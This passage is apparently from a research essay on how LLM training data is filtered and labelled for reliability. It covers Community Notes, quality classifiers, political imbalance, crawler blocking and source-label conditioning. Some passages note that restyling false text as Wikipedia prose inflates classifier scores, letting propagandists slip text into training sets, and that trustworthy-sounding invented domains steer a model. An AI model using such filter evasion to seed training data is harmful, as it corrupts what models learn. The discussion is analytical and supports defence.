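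The model may also be wrong about what divides people. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and gave each user and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. One number matched left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on trust and only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a note about vaccines could win over people in both parties who trust health agencies and still go unpublished because people who distrust those agencies reject it. A panel that mixes only parties would also miss this divide.

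Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also more polarised. When they reran X's public code without some of these raters, the set of published notes changed substantially. Organised groups can exploit this reliance on a few raters. Columbia Journalism Review describes an account that asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of its posts. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change.

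AI accounts also write Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 such notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% reached helpful status, more than double the rate for notes by humans. A developer who trains a model on published notes may therefore be training it partly on the judgements of other models.

A published note is still fairly good evidence that a post was misleading, but the absence of a note is almost no evidence that a post was accurate.

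### What each label should record

An auditor can run these tests only if the labels contain enough information. A single word such as "unreliable" doesn't show what the rater measured or how sure the rater was. A more useful record for an invented outlet might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and subject | Example Daily, health reporting |
| Dates | Claims published January to June 2026, checked in August 2026 |
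| Estimate | 90% of checked claims were true |
| Uncertainty | 100 claims, with a 95% interval from 83% to 94% |
| Origin | Random sample with sources hidden, three left-leaning and three right-leaning checkers, link to the verdicts |

The record needs a subject and dates because reliability can vary by topic and over time. Wikipedia, for example, rates Fox News differently by topic and CNET differently by period. The interval covers only sampling error, so the record should also include the number of claims on which the checkers split along party lines.

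When few of an outlet's claims have been checked, statisticians often improve the estimate of its accuracy by pulling it towards the average for similar outlets. This can reintroduce partisan bias if outlets are grouped by their politics. Suppose two outlets, one on each side, each have 18 true claims out of 20, and the developer adds 20 imaginary claims at the average accuracy of each outlet's political side. If those averages are 95% and 85%, the outlets end up with estimates of 92.5% and 87.5%, despite identical records. The adjusted estimates may be more accurate on average, but one outlet has gained 2.5 points and the other has lost 2.5 because of what other outlets on their side published. Using the average for all outlets on the same subject avoids this, though it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. The developer should keep each outlet's leaning in a separate file that auditors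 can use but the model can't.

The origin field keeps a system from counting one failed fact check three times because three raters relied on it.

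## What quality classifiers select when training text is filtered

Developers could use well-tested reliability labels to choose documents for pretraining, but raters cover only a small fraction of the sites in a training collection. Developers therefore filter with quality classifiers, which usually score a document's text and ignore who published it. These classifiers mostly give high scores to pages that read like an encyclopedia article, a lesson or a helpful answer, so a false page written in one of those styles can score well.

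### How to build a quality classifier

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method:

1. Collect a small set of documents that you consider good.
2. Take a sample of ordinary web pages for comparison.
3. Turn each document into numbers, such as counts of its words and phrases.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Score every document in the full collection and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

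The classifier learns whatever separates the documents in the first set from ordinary pages, not why those documents are good. The difference it learns could be accuracy, but length, vocabulary and formality are much easier to detect.

OpenAI used a quality classifier to filter web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The classifier's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. OpenAI did not release its collection of linked pages, but Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined a public imitation of it in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). The ten most common sites included the BBC, *The New York Times*, Reuters and the *Daily Mail*, which Wikipedia's editors have deprecated as a source. The *Daily Mail* supplied 58,000 documents, so a classifier trained on that collection would learn to favour pages that resemble it.

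A newer method uses a language model to judge text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how researchers used this method to make FineWeb-Edu, a popular training collection. They had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000. They ran the small model over FineWeb, a cleaned-up collection of web pages containing 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

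The small model saves money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a commercial language model label all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million.

Llama 3 scored pages according to written instructions. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. It gets another for covering material relevant to education, even superficially, and a third for introducing key concepts from the school curriculum. The fifth point is for pages that are outstanding for teaching. None of the points depends on whether the page is true, though Llama 3 may have marked down falsehoods it recognised.

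The filter improved test scores, as its makers wanted. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%. But these gains could come from training on more pages about science and history, and they don't show that the filter selects the more accurate of two pages on the same subject.

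DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple program that scores a document from its words and short phrases. The examples of good text used to train it were mostly answers to questions, some written by AI models and others by users of the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The classifier is also very selective. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's process on a sample of the web. Simple rules about things such as language and repetition left 13% of the text. Removing duplicates and applying the classifier then left 2.1%.

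### Whether current filters look for accuracy

Most filters described in 2025 and 2026 have similar aims. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fastText filter whose good examples include question-and-answer collections, educational material and textbook-style text written by AI. For a German collection, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a language model to score 500,000 documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses FineWeb-Edu's instructions and adds only information about the language. A detailed hoax can seem very informative, so a high score for information value does not show that a document is reliable.

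*InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a model with 209 billion parameters, describes an exception. The model's developers ran a misinformation classifier over a set of high-quality Chinese and English websites to remove factually incorrect content. Where an error could be corrected, they had a strong language model rewrite the text.

This filter does target accuracy, but it uses the content of a page, not the publisher's record. It covers only sites that the developers had already judged good, and their description gives no error rates. A model that corrects other people's text relies partly on what it has already learned, so it may wrongly change a true report that conflicts with that. A reliability label from a random sample of checked claims would provide some outside evidence.

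Classifiers that reward educational text are also easy to influence through style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and by about 0.4 with two classifiers associated with Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the rewritten documents passed the usual cutoff of 3 after originally scoring 2 or less.

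A clearer page may be more useful for teaching, so some of the increase could be justified. But rewriting a page doesn't make its claims truer, and a propagandist could use the same method to get more text into a training collection.

Part of the problem seems to come from the language model that supplied the original scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers chose documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

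### Which student newspapers pass the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing a quality classifier selects. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description because OpenAI had not released it. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and popular linked pages, and the same amount of ordinary web text. It sorted 91.7% of new documents into the correct group.

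The researchers then collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers had published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers are useful for this because students all over the country write them on similar subjects, and they could match each school to census data about its area. The collection is not a random sample, since all the schools used the same website template.

The filter strongly preferred some topics and styles. It gave each article a probability of being high quality, and the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of different features in 10,000 opinion pieces:

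| Feature of the article | Change in quality score |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election, compared with food | +35 points |
| About sport, compared with food | +25 points |
| Twice as long | +9 points |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 points |

None of these features makes an article more accurate. A student reviewing the school canteen in the first person may be a more reliable source than one repeating national political news.

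Scores also varied with where the students lived. Across 968 schools, a newspaper's average score was about one point higher for each doubling of local home values, each 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees, or each 14-point fall in the percentage of people living in rural areas. The regression predicts a score about 11 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees than for a school of the same size in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

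Another version of the analysis added the Republican share of each county's 2016 vote. Counties that voted more Republican had significantly lower scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues point out that these factors overlap heavily and consider wealth and geography a more plausible influence on students' writing than their parents' politics. They are probably right about the cause, but a filter like this would still let through less writing from Republican areas, even though it contains no rule about politics.

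### Reliable and unreliable news get the same scores

The same study tested the filter on professional news. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it had rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085), and the filter rated many articles from unreliable outlets as high quality.

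A real difference can exist even when a result isn't significant, but here it would have to be small. With samples this large, a *p* of 0.085 means that the percentages of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by about two points at most, whatever cutoff a developer had chosen. Passing the filter was therefore almost no evidence that an article came from a reliable outlet.

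The test relies on ratings of whole outlets, so some articles in the unreliable group were probably accurate. Critics' objections to Media Bias/Fact Check also apply to the ratings. But a filter that was good at detecting accuracy should still have separated the two groups to some extent.

The filter didn't match other standards of quality well either. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question affected the filter's scores far more than the quality of the writing did. It also rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

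Later research has mostly examined whose text the filters exclude. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which quality filters left out particular communities and topics, or removed minority dialects. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the FineWeb-Edu classifier favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse than one trained on FineWeb at predicting African American English on Twitter.

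FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so anyone could repeat the factuality test on it. A better version would compare accurate and inaccurate articles on the same subject, because a filter that scores science pages highly could appear to detect accuracy if the reliable outlets published more science.

### How much left-leaning and right-leaning text models read

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three families of open models and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

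| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (broad pretraining text for OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (more filtered text for OLMo 3's later pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining text for Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining text for Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3's example answers for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
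| OLMo 3's preference data for post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, though most documents were neutral. Filtering doesn't seem to explain the imbalance, because the more filtered of OLMo 3's two pretraining collections had a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than the broad one. But the two collections also differ in content, so isolating the filter's effect would require comparing the same set of documents before and after filtering.

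The ratios are uncertain. In a test on news articles, the language models missed 41% of the left-leaning articles but only 25% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests the true ratios are higher. But their instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as right-leaning. "Estate tax" is the tax's official name, so the models may have labeled some neutral articles left-leaning.

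Ceron and colleagues also tried to confirm the imbalance using the web addresses of news articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the political documents from outlets on their list in Dolma 3, 79.9% in Dolmino 3 and 85.9% in RefinedWeb. But the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the left would supply 78.7% even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.5 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in Dolma 3, and only about 1.1 times as many in Dolmino 3.

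The researchers then compared the training data with the models' outputs on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They measured how strongly documents leaned for or against each policy and how consistently the model trained on them agreed with related statements. The average correlation was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

The text plausibly gave the models their opinions, but Ceron and colleagues say their results don't show causation. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the four pretraining collections had very similar political profiles, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model would therefore probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy, so the imbalance alone doesn't show whether the selection of documents was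 biased.

### Reliable outlets are more likely to block crawlers

Some text never reaches a filter because its publisher keeps it out. Websites can post a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may copy. Compliance is voluntary, but studies have found that the main AI companies' crawlers comply.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. The files disallowed OpenAI's training crawler at 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

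These blocks could substantially reduce the share of training text that comes from more reliable outlets. Suppose outlets with high and low ratings publish equal amounts of text. A crawler that obeys the blocks could collect 44.6% of the text from the highly rated outlets and 96.3% from the low-rated ones. The highly rated outlets' share would then fall from 50% to about 32% before any filtering. The actual loss may be smaller because developers can buy access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

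The political effect of crawler blocking depends on how one measures an outlet's leaning. Using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the researchers found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also classified about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. By that measure, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked the crawler, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. Both measures suggest that crawlers lose more text from the political centre, but only the first shows a large difference between left and right.

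Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the consequences in FineWeb and found a shift towards more partisan text and less text from highly factual outlets. It is safer to use only the direction of this shift, not their percentages. They report that strongly right-leaning content made up 19.3% of the text in 2020 and strongly left-leaning content 18.9%, a total of 38.2%, but elsewhere they put strongly partisan sites of both kinds at 27.7% for the same year. These figures can't all be shares of the same total, and the researchers don't explain what each is a percentage of.

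They also ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples from different years to see whether the blocks had lowered educational quality. The share of FineWeb that scored at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. If highly factual outlets were supplying less of the text, a developer watching only these scores would not have noticed.

### Removing, down-weighting or repeating text by source

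A developer who does have reliability labels can apply them in several ways. Removal is the simplest, but it also throws away an unreliable outlet's true reports, including any that nobody else published. Down-weighting means that the model sees less of a source. With a weight of one quarter, each article has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a pass through the data. Repetition means showing the model text from better sources more than once. (Developers can also keep the text and mark its origin.)

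An invented collection shows how each choice affects the political mix. Suppose it contains 600 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning articles, and every outlet's label gives its true accuracy:

| Outlet's accuracy | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 100 |
| 85% | 200 | 150 |
| 65% | 100 | 150 |

The labels are fair, but the results still differ:

| What the developer does | Left to right | Average accuracy |
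|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.5 to 1 | 84% |
| Remove outlets below 80% | 2 to 1 | 90% |
| Remove outlets below 90% | 3 to 1 | 95% |
| Give outlets below 80% a weight of one quarter | 1.8 to 1 | 88% |
| Show articles from the 95% outlets twice | 1.8 to 1 | 87% |
| Keep the best 75% of each side | 1.5 to 1 | 89% |

A strict cutoff doubles the original imbalance even though the labels are unbiased. If the left-leaning outlets were the less accurate ones, the same cutoff would shift the mix toward right-leaning articles instead. The last option preserves the balance by treating outlets unequally. It keeps 50 right-leaning articles from outlets that are accurate 65% of the time and drops 50 left-leaning articles from outlets that are accurate 85% of the time.

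No choice here is neutral. A developer who cares mainly about facts has good reason to accept the shift, while one who worries about the model's opinions may not. An outlet's poor record on facts is a good reason to drop its news reports but a weaker one to drop its opinion columns, so a developer could apply the cutoff only to news and balance the opinion pieces separately.

Down-weighting has a precedent in early quality filters. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) reports that some developers sampled pages by score and deliberately kept some low-scoring ones to limit the effect of the classifier's biases. This makes sense for reliability labels too, because a mistaken label then reduces an outlet's influence without eliminating it. But down-weighting won't keep out a widely repeated falsehood. If 1,000 sites repeat a rumour and each gets a weight of one quarter,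 the model will still see it about 250 times in each pass.

Repeating good text is useful when it is scarce, but the returns diminish. Mohri and colleagues cite research that found this starts at about four passes through the same data. Repeating a trusted newspaper also repeats its mistakes, so its false claims get the same boost as its true ones.

### Whether a model needs some bad text

Removing unreliable text could leave a model worse at recognising it. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb predicted text from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content, better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. This is only a hint, because predicting how people write on 4chan is different from knowing which of their claims are false. Still, an assistant that searches the web will encounter such pages, and some familiarity with them may help.

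The best evidence that large models can tolerate bad text comes from Mohri and colleagues. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens from the web and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering. But with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted test documents better after learning from the unfiltered sample. Some models improved when the researchers added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

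Developers can't yet apply this result at full scale. The researchers estimate that, for a 240-trillion-token collection, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They also mostly measured how well models predicted text, which is different from how often models give true answers.

False claims may be more harmful than scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it is trained often enough on the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen." They argue that such text is rare, and checked by searching the web collection for documents related to test questions in four academic subjects. For each astronomy question, for example, they found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. In all four subjects,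 supporting documents were at least 12 times as common. These results are reassuring about textbook facts, but they are much weaker evidence about vaccines, elections or wars, where people have more reason to publish falsehoods.

Findings from other research are mixed. Mohri and colleagues cite one study's argument that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations and makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. They also cite a study in an artificial setting where junk data greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. Neither settles the question for unreliable news. The words usually give away toxic language, but a false report may look exactly like a true one, so reading more false reports won't necessarily teach a model to spot them. A model can also learn about hoaxes from reliable articles that debunk them.

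A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes low-rated outlets, then ask both to judge new articles that fact-checkers have already examined. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to remove pages whose main claims fact-checkers have found false, and to give the rest of an unreliable outlet's text a low weight.

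## Labelling training text with its source

Filtering requires a developer to decide which pages to leave out of the training data. Metadata conditioning avoids that choice by keeping the pages and labelling each one with its source. The model could then learn how people write on 4chan without treating a post there like an encyclopedia article. There is good evidence that these labels can make training more efficient, but much less evidence that they make a model rely on good sources more than bad ones.

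### How metadata conditioning works

Gao and colleagues put a short label, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before each document. Training normally reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error, over every token. Here the loss covers only the document, so the model uses the label as context but isn't trained to predict it. In early trials, including the label in the loss slightly lowered test scores.

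The plain text in the last 10% of training matters a lot. When the researchers left it out and tested the model without labels, it averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The method also improved results for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and for three different web collections.

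The labels raised scores on ten tests by an average of one percentage point, but the researchers trained each model only once. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, and fell by 1.6 points on a test of social understanding. The most relevant test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The labels raised that score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training an ordinary model on more text raised it to 37.8%. The test has at most 1,000 questions, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance.

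### What the model does with a domain name

A user can also put a domain in front of a question. Gao and colleagues compared a real trivia site, Fact Monster, with 4chan on four tests, giving the model no worked examples:

| Domain before the question | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
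| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The same model with the same knowledge therefore gave more correct answers when the prompt named a better source. It also produced toxic text much less often when the prompt named Wikipedia.

The domain doesn't have to exist to improve results. When the researchers made up an address for each of their ten tests, including factquizmaster.com, the labelled model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses made almost no difference to an ordinary model. The labelled model had evidently learned to respond to what a name suggests, which is useful for steering it but worrying if anyone can register a trustworthy-sounding name.

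During training, though, the meaning of the names hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced every domain with its own random string, the model again averaged 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well (56.6%), while labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", did worse (56.2%). The labels therefore seem to help mainly by grouping similar documents.

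Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, or it may just organise the text better without learning anything about quality. Only the first would mean learning which sources to trust. The results with random strings don't rule it out, because a model could learn that one string usually comes before careful articles and another before jokes. Random strings would, however, stop the model from connecting a site's articles with what other sites say about it. If articles from *The Onion* were labelled "7dsjuj3a", the model couldn't connect them with an article in *The New York Times* that calls *The Onion* satirical.

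### When labels help and when they don't

Later studies also found that source labels can speed up training, but the benefit depends on the details. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu. They used full web addresses as labels and left them off 10% of the text throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with labels matched one trained without them on 100 billion.

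That result held only when each test question came with five worked examples, as in the main tests by Gao and colleagues. With the examples, the labelled model averaged 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried the original recipe, which puts all the plain text at the end, and found no gain. They point out that their data, models and testing software were different.

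An experiment with artificial languages suggests why longer prompts help. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 sets of grammatical rules. Five two-way choices determined which set each string followed, and labels on half of the training strings revealed some or all of those choices. They then gave each trained model the start of new strings, without labels, and measured how often it finished them grammatically.

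| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels revealing three choices | Labels revealing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that models trained with detailed labels couldn't infer the rules from five symbols, probably because the labels had made this inference unnecessary during training. With more symbols, they matched the other models and sometimes did slightly better.

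This could be a drawback for source reliability. People often paste a sentence or two into a chat and ask whether it is true, and a model trained only on labelled text might be worse at guessing what kind of site the passage came from. The 0% is not a forecast for English, because five English words usually reveal more than five symbols of an invented grammar. But a developer who uses labels should still test the model on short, unlabelled passages, and probably leave the labels off some of the training text.

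Developers have used source labels on a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes labels giving each document's type, language, subject and source. The model also had to predict these labels for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens. The developers then removed the labels from the loss but kept them in the text, expecting that the model had learned to use them. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on news articles, with or without the address, country and continent of each source. Its purpose is to help models answer questions that depend on where someone lives. Both projects are much closer to real pretraining than the experiments with artificial grammars, but neither was meant to make a model trust reliable sources more.

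### Whether models come to believe reliable sources more

A model trained on text labelled by site can learn that one site says a vaccine is safe and another says it is dangerous, and predict both very well. Doing so doesn't require learning which site is right. Without labels, the model has to predict the mixture. If 700 of 1,000 unlabelled documents repeat a myth, a model that predicts them perfectly will give the myth a probability of about 0.7, however good its earlier labels were.

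A few experiments have tested something closer to belief. In one, described at the start, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used made-up aliases and meaningless tags. They counted a statement as absorbed if the model treated it as true when answering related questions. For example, a statement with the distrusted tag might link the alias "abc" to Socrates, although the training answers about abc fit someone else.

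The researchers used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. The questions and answers that gave the tags their meaning appeared only in the first stage of training. The new statements in the second stage were all correct regardless of tag, and nothing in that stage rewarded the model for using the tags. The model still absorbed the statements with the trusted tag more fully.

The researchers call this difference "small but significant", based on 20 runs with different random choices. It was larger when they asked the models directly for the name behind an alias. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and part of its growth with model size may come from what the models had already learned. A model that has learned nothing about Socrates can't detect that answers about abc don't fit him. The effect also depended on wording, appearing only when the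 famous person's name came last in the statement.

The researchers gave some of the new statements a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with these statements than with those carrying the trusted tag. This is hard to explain, because if the model had simply learned to trust one source and distrust another, its results for an unknown source should have fallen between the two. When the researchers combined the two training stages into one, the model did better with the trusted tag, so the order of training may matter.

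The cause of the main effect is also uncertain. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. For statements with the trusted tag, this direction was closer to the one for answering questions about the statement, so learning one also helped with the other. This difference was present before the model had trained on those statements. The researchers also looked for signs that the model recalled a statement's tag when it answered, and found none in the standard set-up. If that is also true of real sources, teaching a model to trust an outlet less won't remove what it has already learned from that outlet.

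Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of 60 invented chatbots and attributed them to two invented publications, *TechNews* and *BusinessNews*, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. The training data also contained unattributed descriptions of 40 of the chatbots, each matching one publication's account. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

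| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched *TechNews* | Share of answers that matched *TechNews* |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which publication to follow, but its answers favored *TechNews* almost as strongly when it was right 75% of the time as when it was always right. That is sensible if the model can give only one answer, since the more reliable source is more likely to be right. But the answers don't show whether the model was less sure of the 75% source, as it should have been. The test also covered only what the model could recall. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether it would act on the better source's description, their early results were inconclusive.

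A source label can also affect how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies, about people whose details appeared 100 times each, and the rest was about people who rarely appeared more than once. Models trained on this mix stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained on the useful biographies alone. Putting the same special token before every useful biography shrank the reduction to a factor of two. When the useful details appeared 300 times each instead of 100, the token eliminated the reduction.

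Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can discover knowledge-rich domains on their own. That may be true, but the "junk" in their experiment was too rare to learn, rather than false. When they filled seven-eighths of the text with repetitive material about 1,000 people, it did no harm, so a website that repeats the same hoax every day could look useful by this standard.

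These are small, early experiments with invented sources, and the larger studies since then have mostly measured training speed and general test scores. Nobody seems to have repeated the early experiments in full pretraining with real outlets. Researchers could do this by adding made-up but harmless facts to articles from outlets of known accuracy, training models with and without source labels, then asking the models about those facts without naming a source.

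### Agreement with the rest of the corpus

In the experiments by Krasheninnikov and Berglund, a source only had to agree with the rest of the training data to count as reliable. A web corpus that leans one way politically could therefore teach a model that outlets with the same lean are reliable.

Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet each publish 100 claims. They are equally accurate, but on 40 contested claims they always contradict each other, and the rest of the corpus sides with the left-leaning outlet three times out of four. On everyday subjects, the rest of the corpus is right. (All the numbers are invented.)

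| | Left-leaning outlet | Right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday claims that are true (of 60) | 54 | 54 |
| Contested claims that are true (of 40) | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Contested claims the corpus supports (of 40) | 30 | 10 |
| Agreement with the corpus | 84% | 64% |

A model that mistook agreement for accuracy would raise its probability for a claim from 0.30 to 0.69 when the left-leaning outlet asserted it, but only to 0.43 when the right-leaning outlet did. The correct probability is 0.55 in both cases. If the corpus leaned right, the two outlets' figures would be reversed. The risk is real, because left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection that Ceron and colleagues examined, although a count of documents doesn't show which claims they support.

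The bias could also reinforce itself, because a model that learned to trust an outlet for agreeing with the majority might then accept the outlet's mistakes too. In another version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags right only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false statements with the trusted tag more than true statements with the distrusted one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings and widespread social biases could gain credibility this way.

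In the method's defence, agreement is usually a good guide to truth. If ten newspapers independently get a date wrong, they will probably print several different dates, while those that get it right will all print the same one. But like averaging raters' scores, this fails when sources share a mistake, such as a copied rumour or an error that suits one political side. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that models repeat common human falsehoods, as expected from a training objective that "carries no prior toward truth".

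Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the argument that a language model's internal states are correct if they help it model its training text, whether or not they match the world. But the paper adds that accurate states will probably help, since people write about the world they live in.

That reply is convincing for geography or cooking, where many different kinds of text depend on the same facts. It is weaker for politics, because predicting what a partisan columnist will write depends on what the columnist believes, and the truth may not help. Source labels make it even easier to predict such text without learning what is true, because the model can learn what each side says without reconciling their claims.

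Developers can use independently checked facts, such as election results, court rulings and official statistics, to teach a model which labels to trust, rather than leaving that to the corpus. The tag experiment suggests how, because its questions and answers determined which tag the model trusted. A developer could write those questions and answers from verified facts.

If the developer in the example above checks only the 60 everyday claims, both outlets score 90%, so the political bias is gone. But the model will trust both far too much on contested subjects, where each is right only half the time. The developer also needs checked facts about contested subjects, and those facts are the hardest to find. Choosing mostly facts that embarrass one side could also introduce bias, so the developer should choose them at random, as in an audit of ratings.

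It isn't clear how many checked facts would be enough. Berglund and colleagues needed only 40 chatbots, but their experiment had just two sources and very little other text. With 40 facts for each of 10,000 outlets, a developer would have to check 400,000 facts, and those might still have little effect among trillions of tokens. It may be easier to estimate each outlet's reliability from a sample of checked claims before training, and attach the estimate to its documents as a score.

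### Domain names or reliability scores

Domain names are free and available for almost every web page, including pages on sites that no one has rated. With these labels, the model learns each site's reputation from the corpus. That reputation can vary by subject, but it also reflects any bias in the corpus. A score uses the raters' judgement instead, so any bias in their ratings goes straight into training. But a table of scores is much easier to audit than what a model has learned about 10,000 domains.

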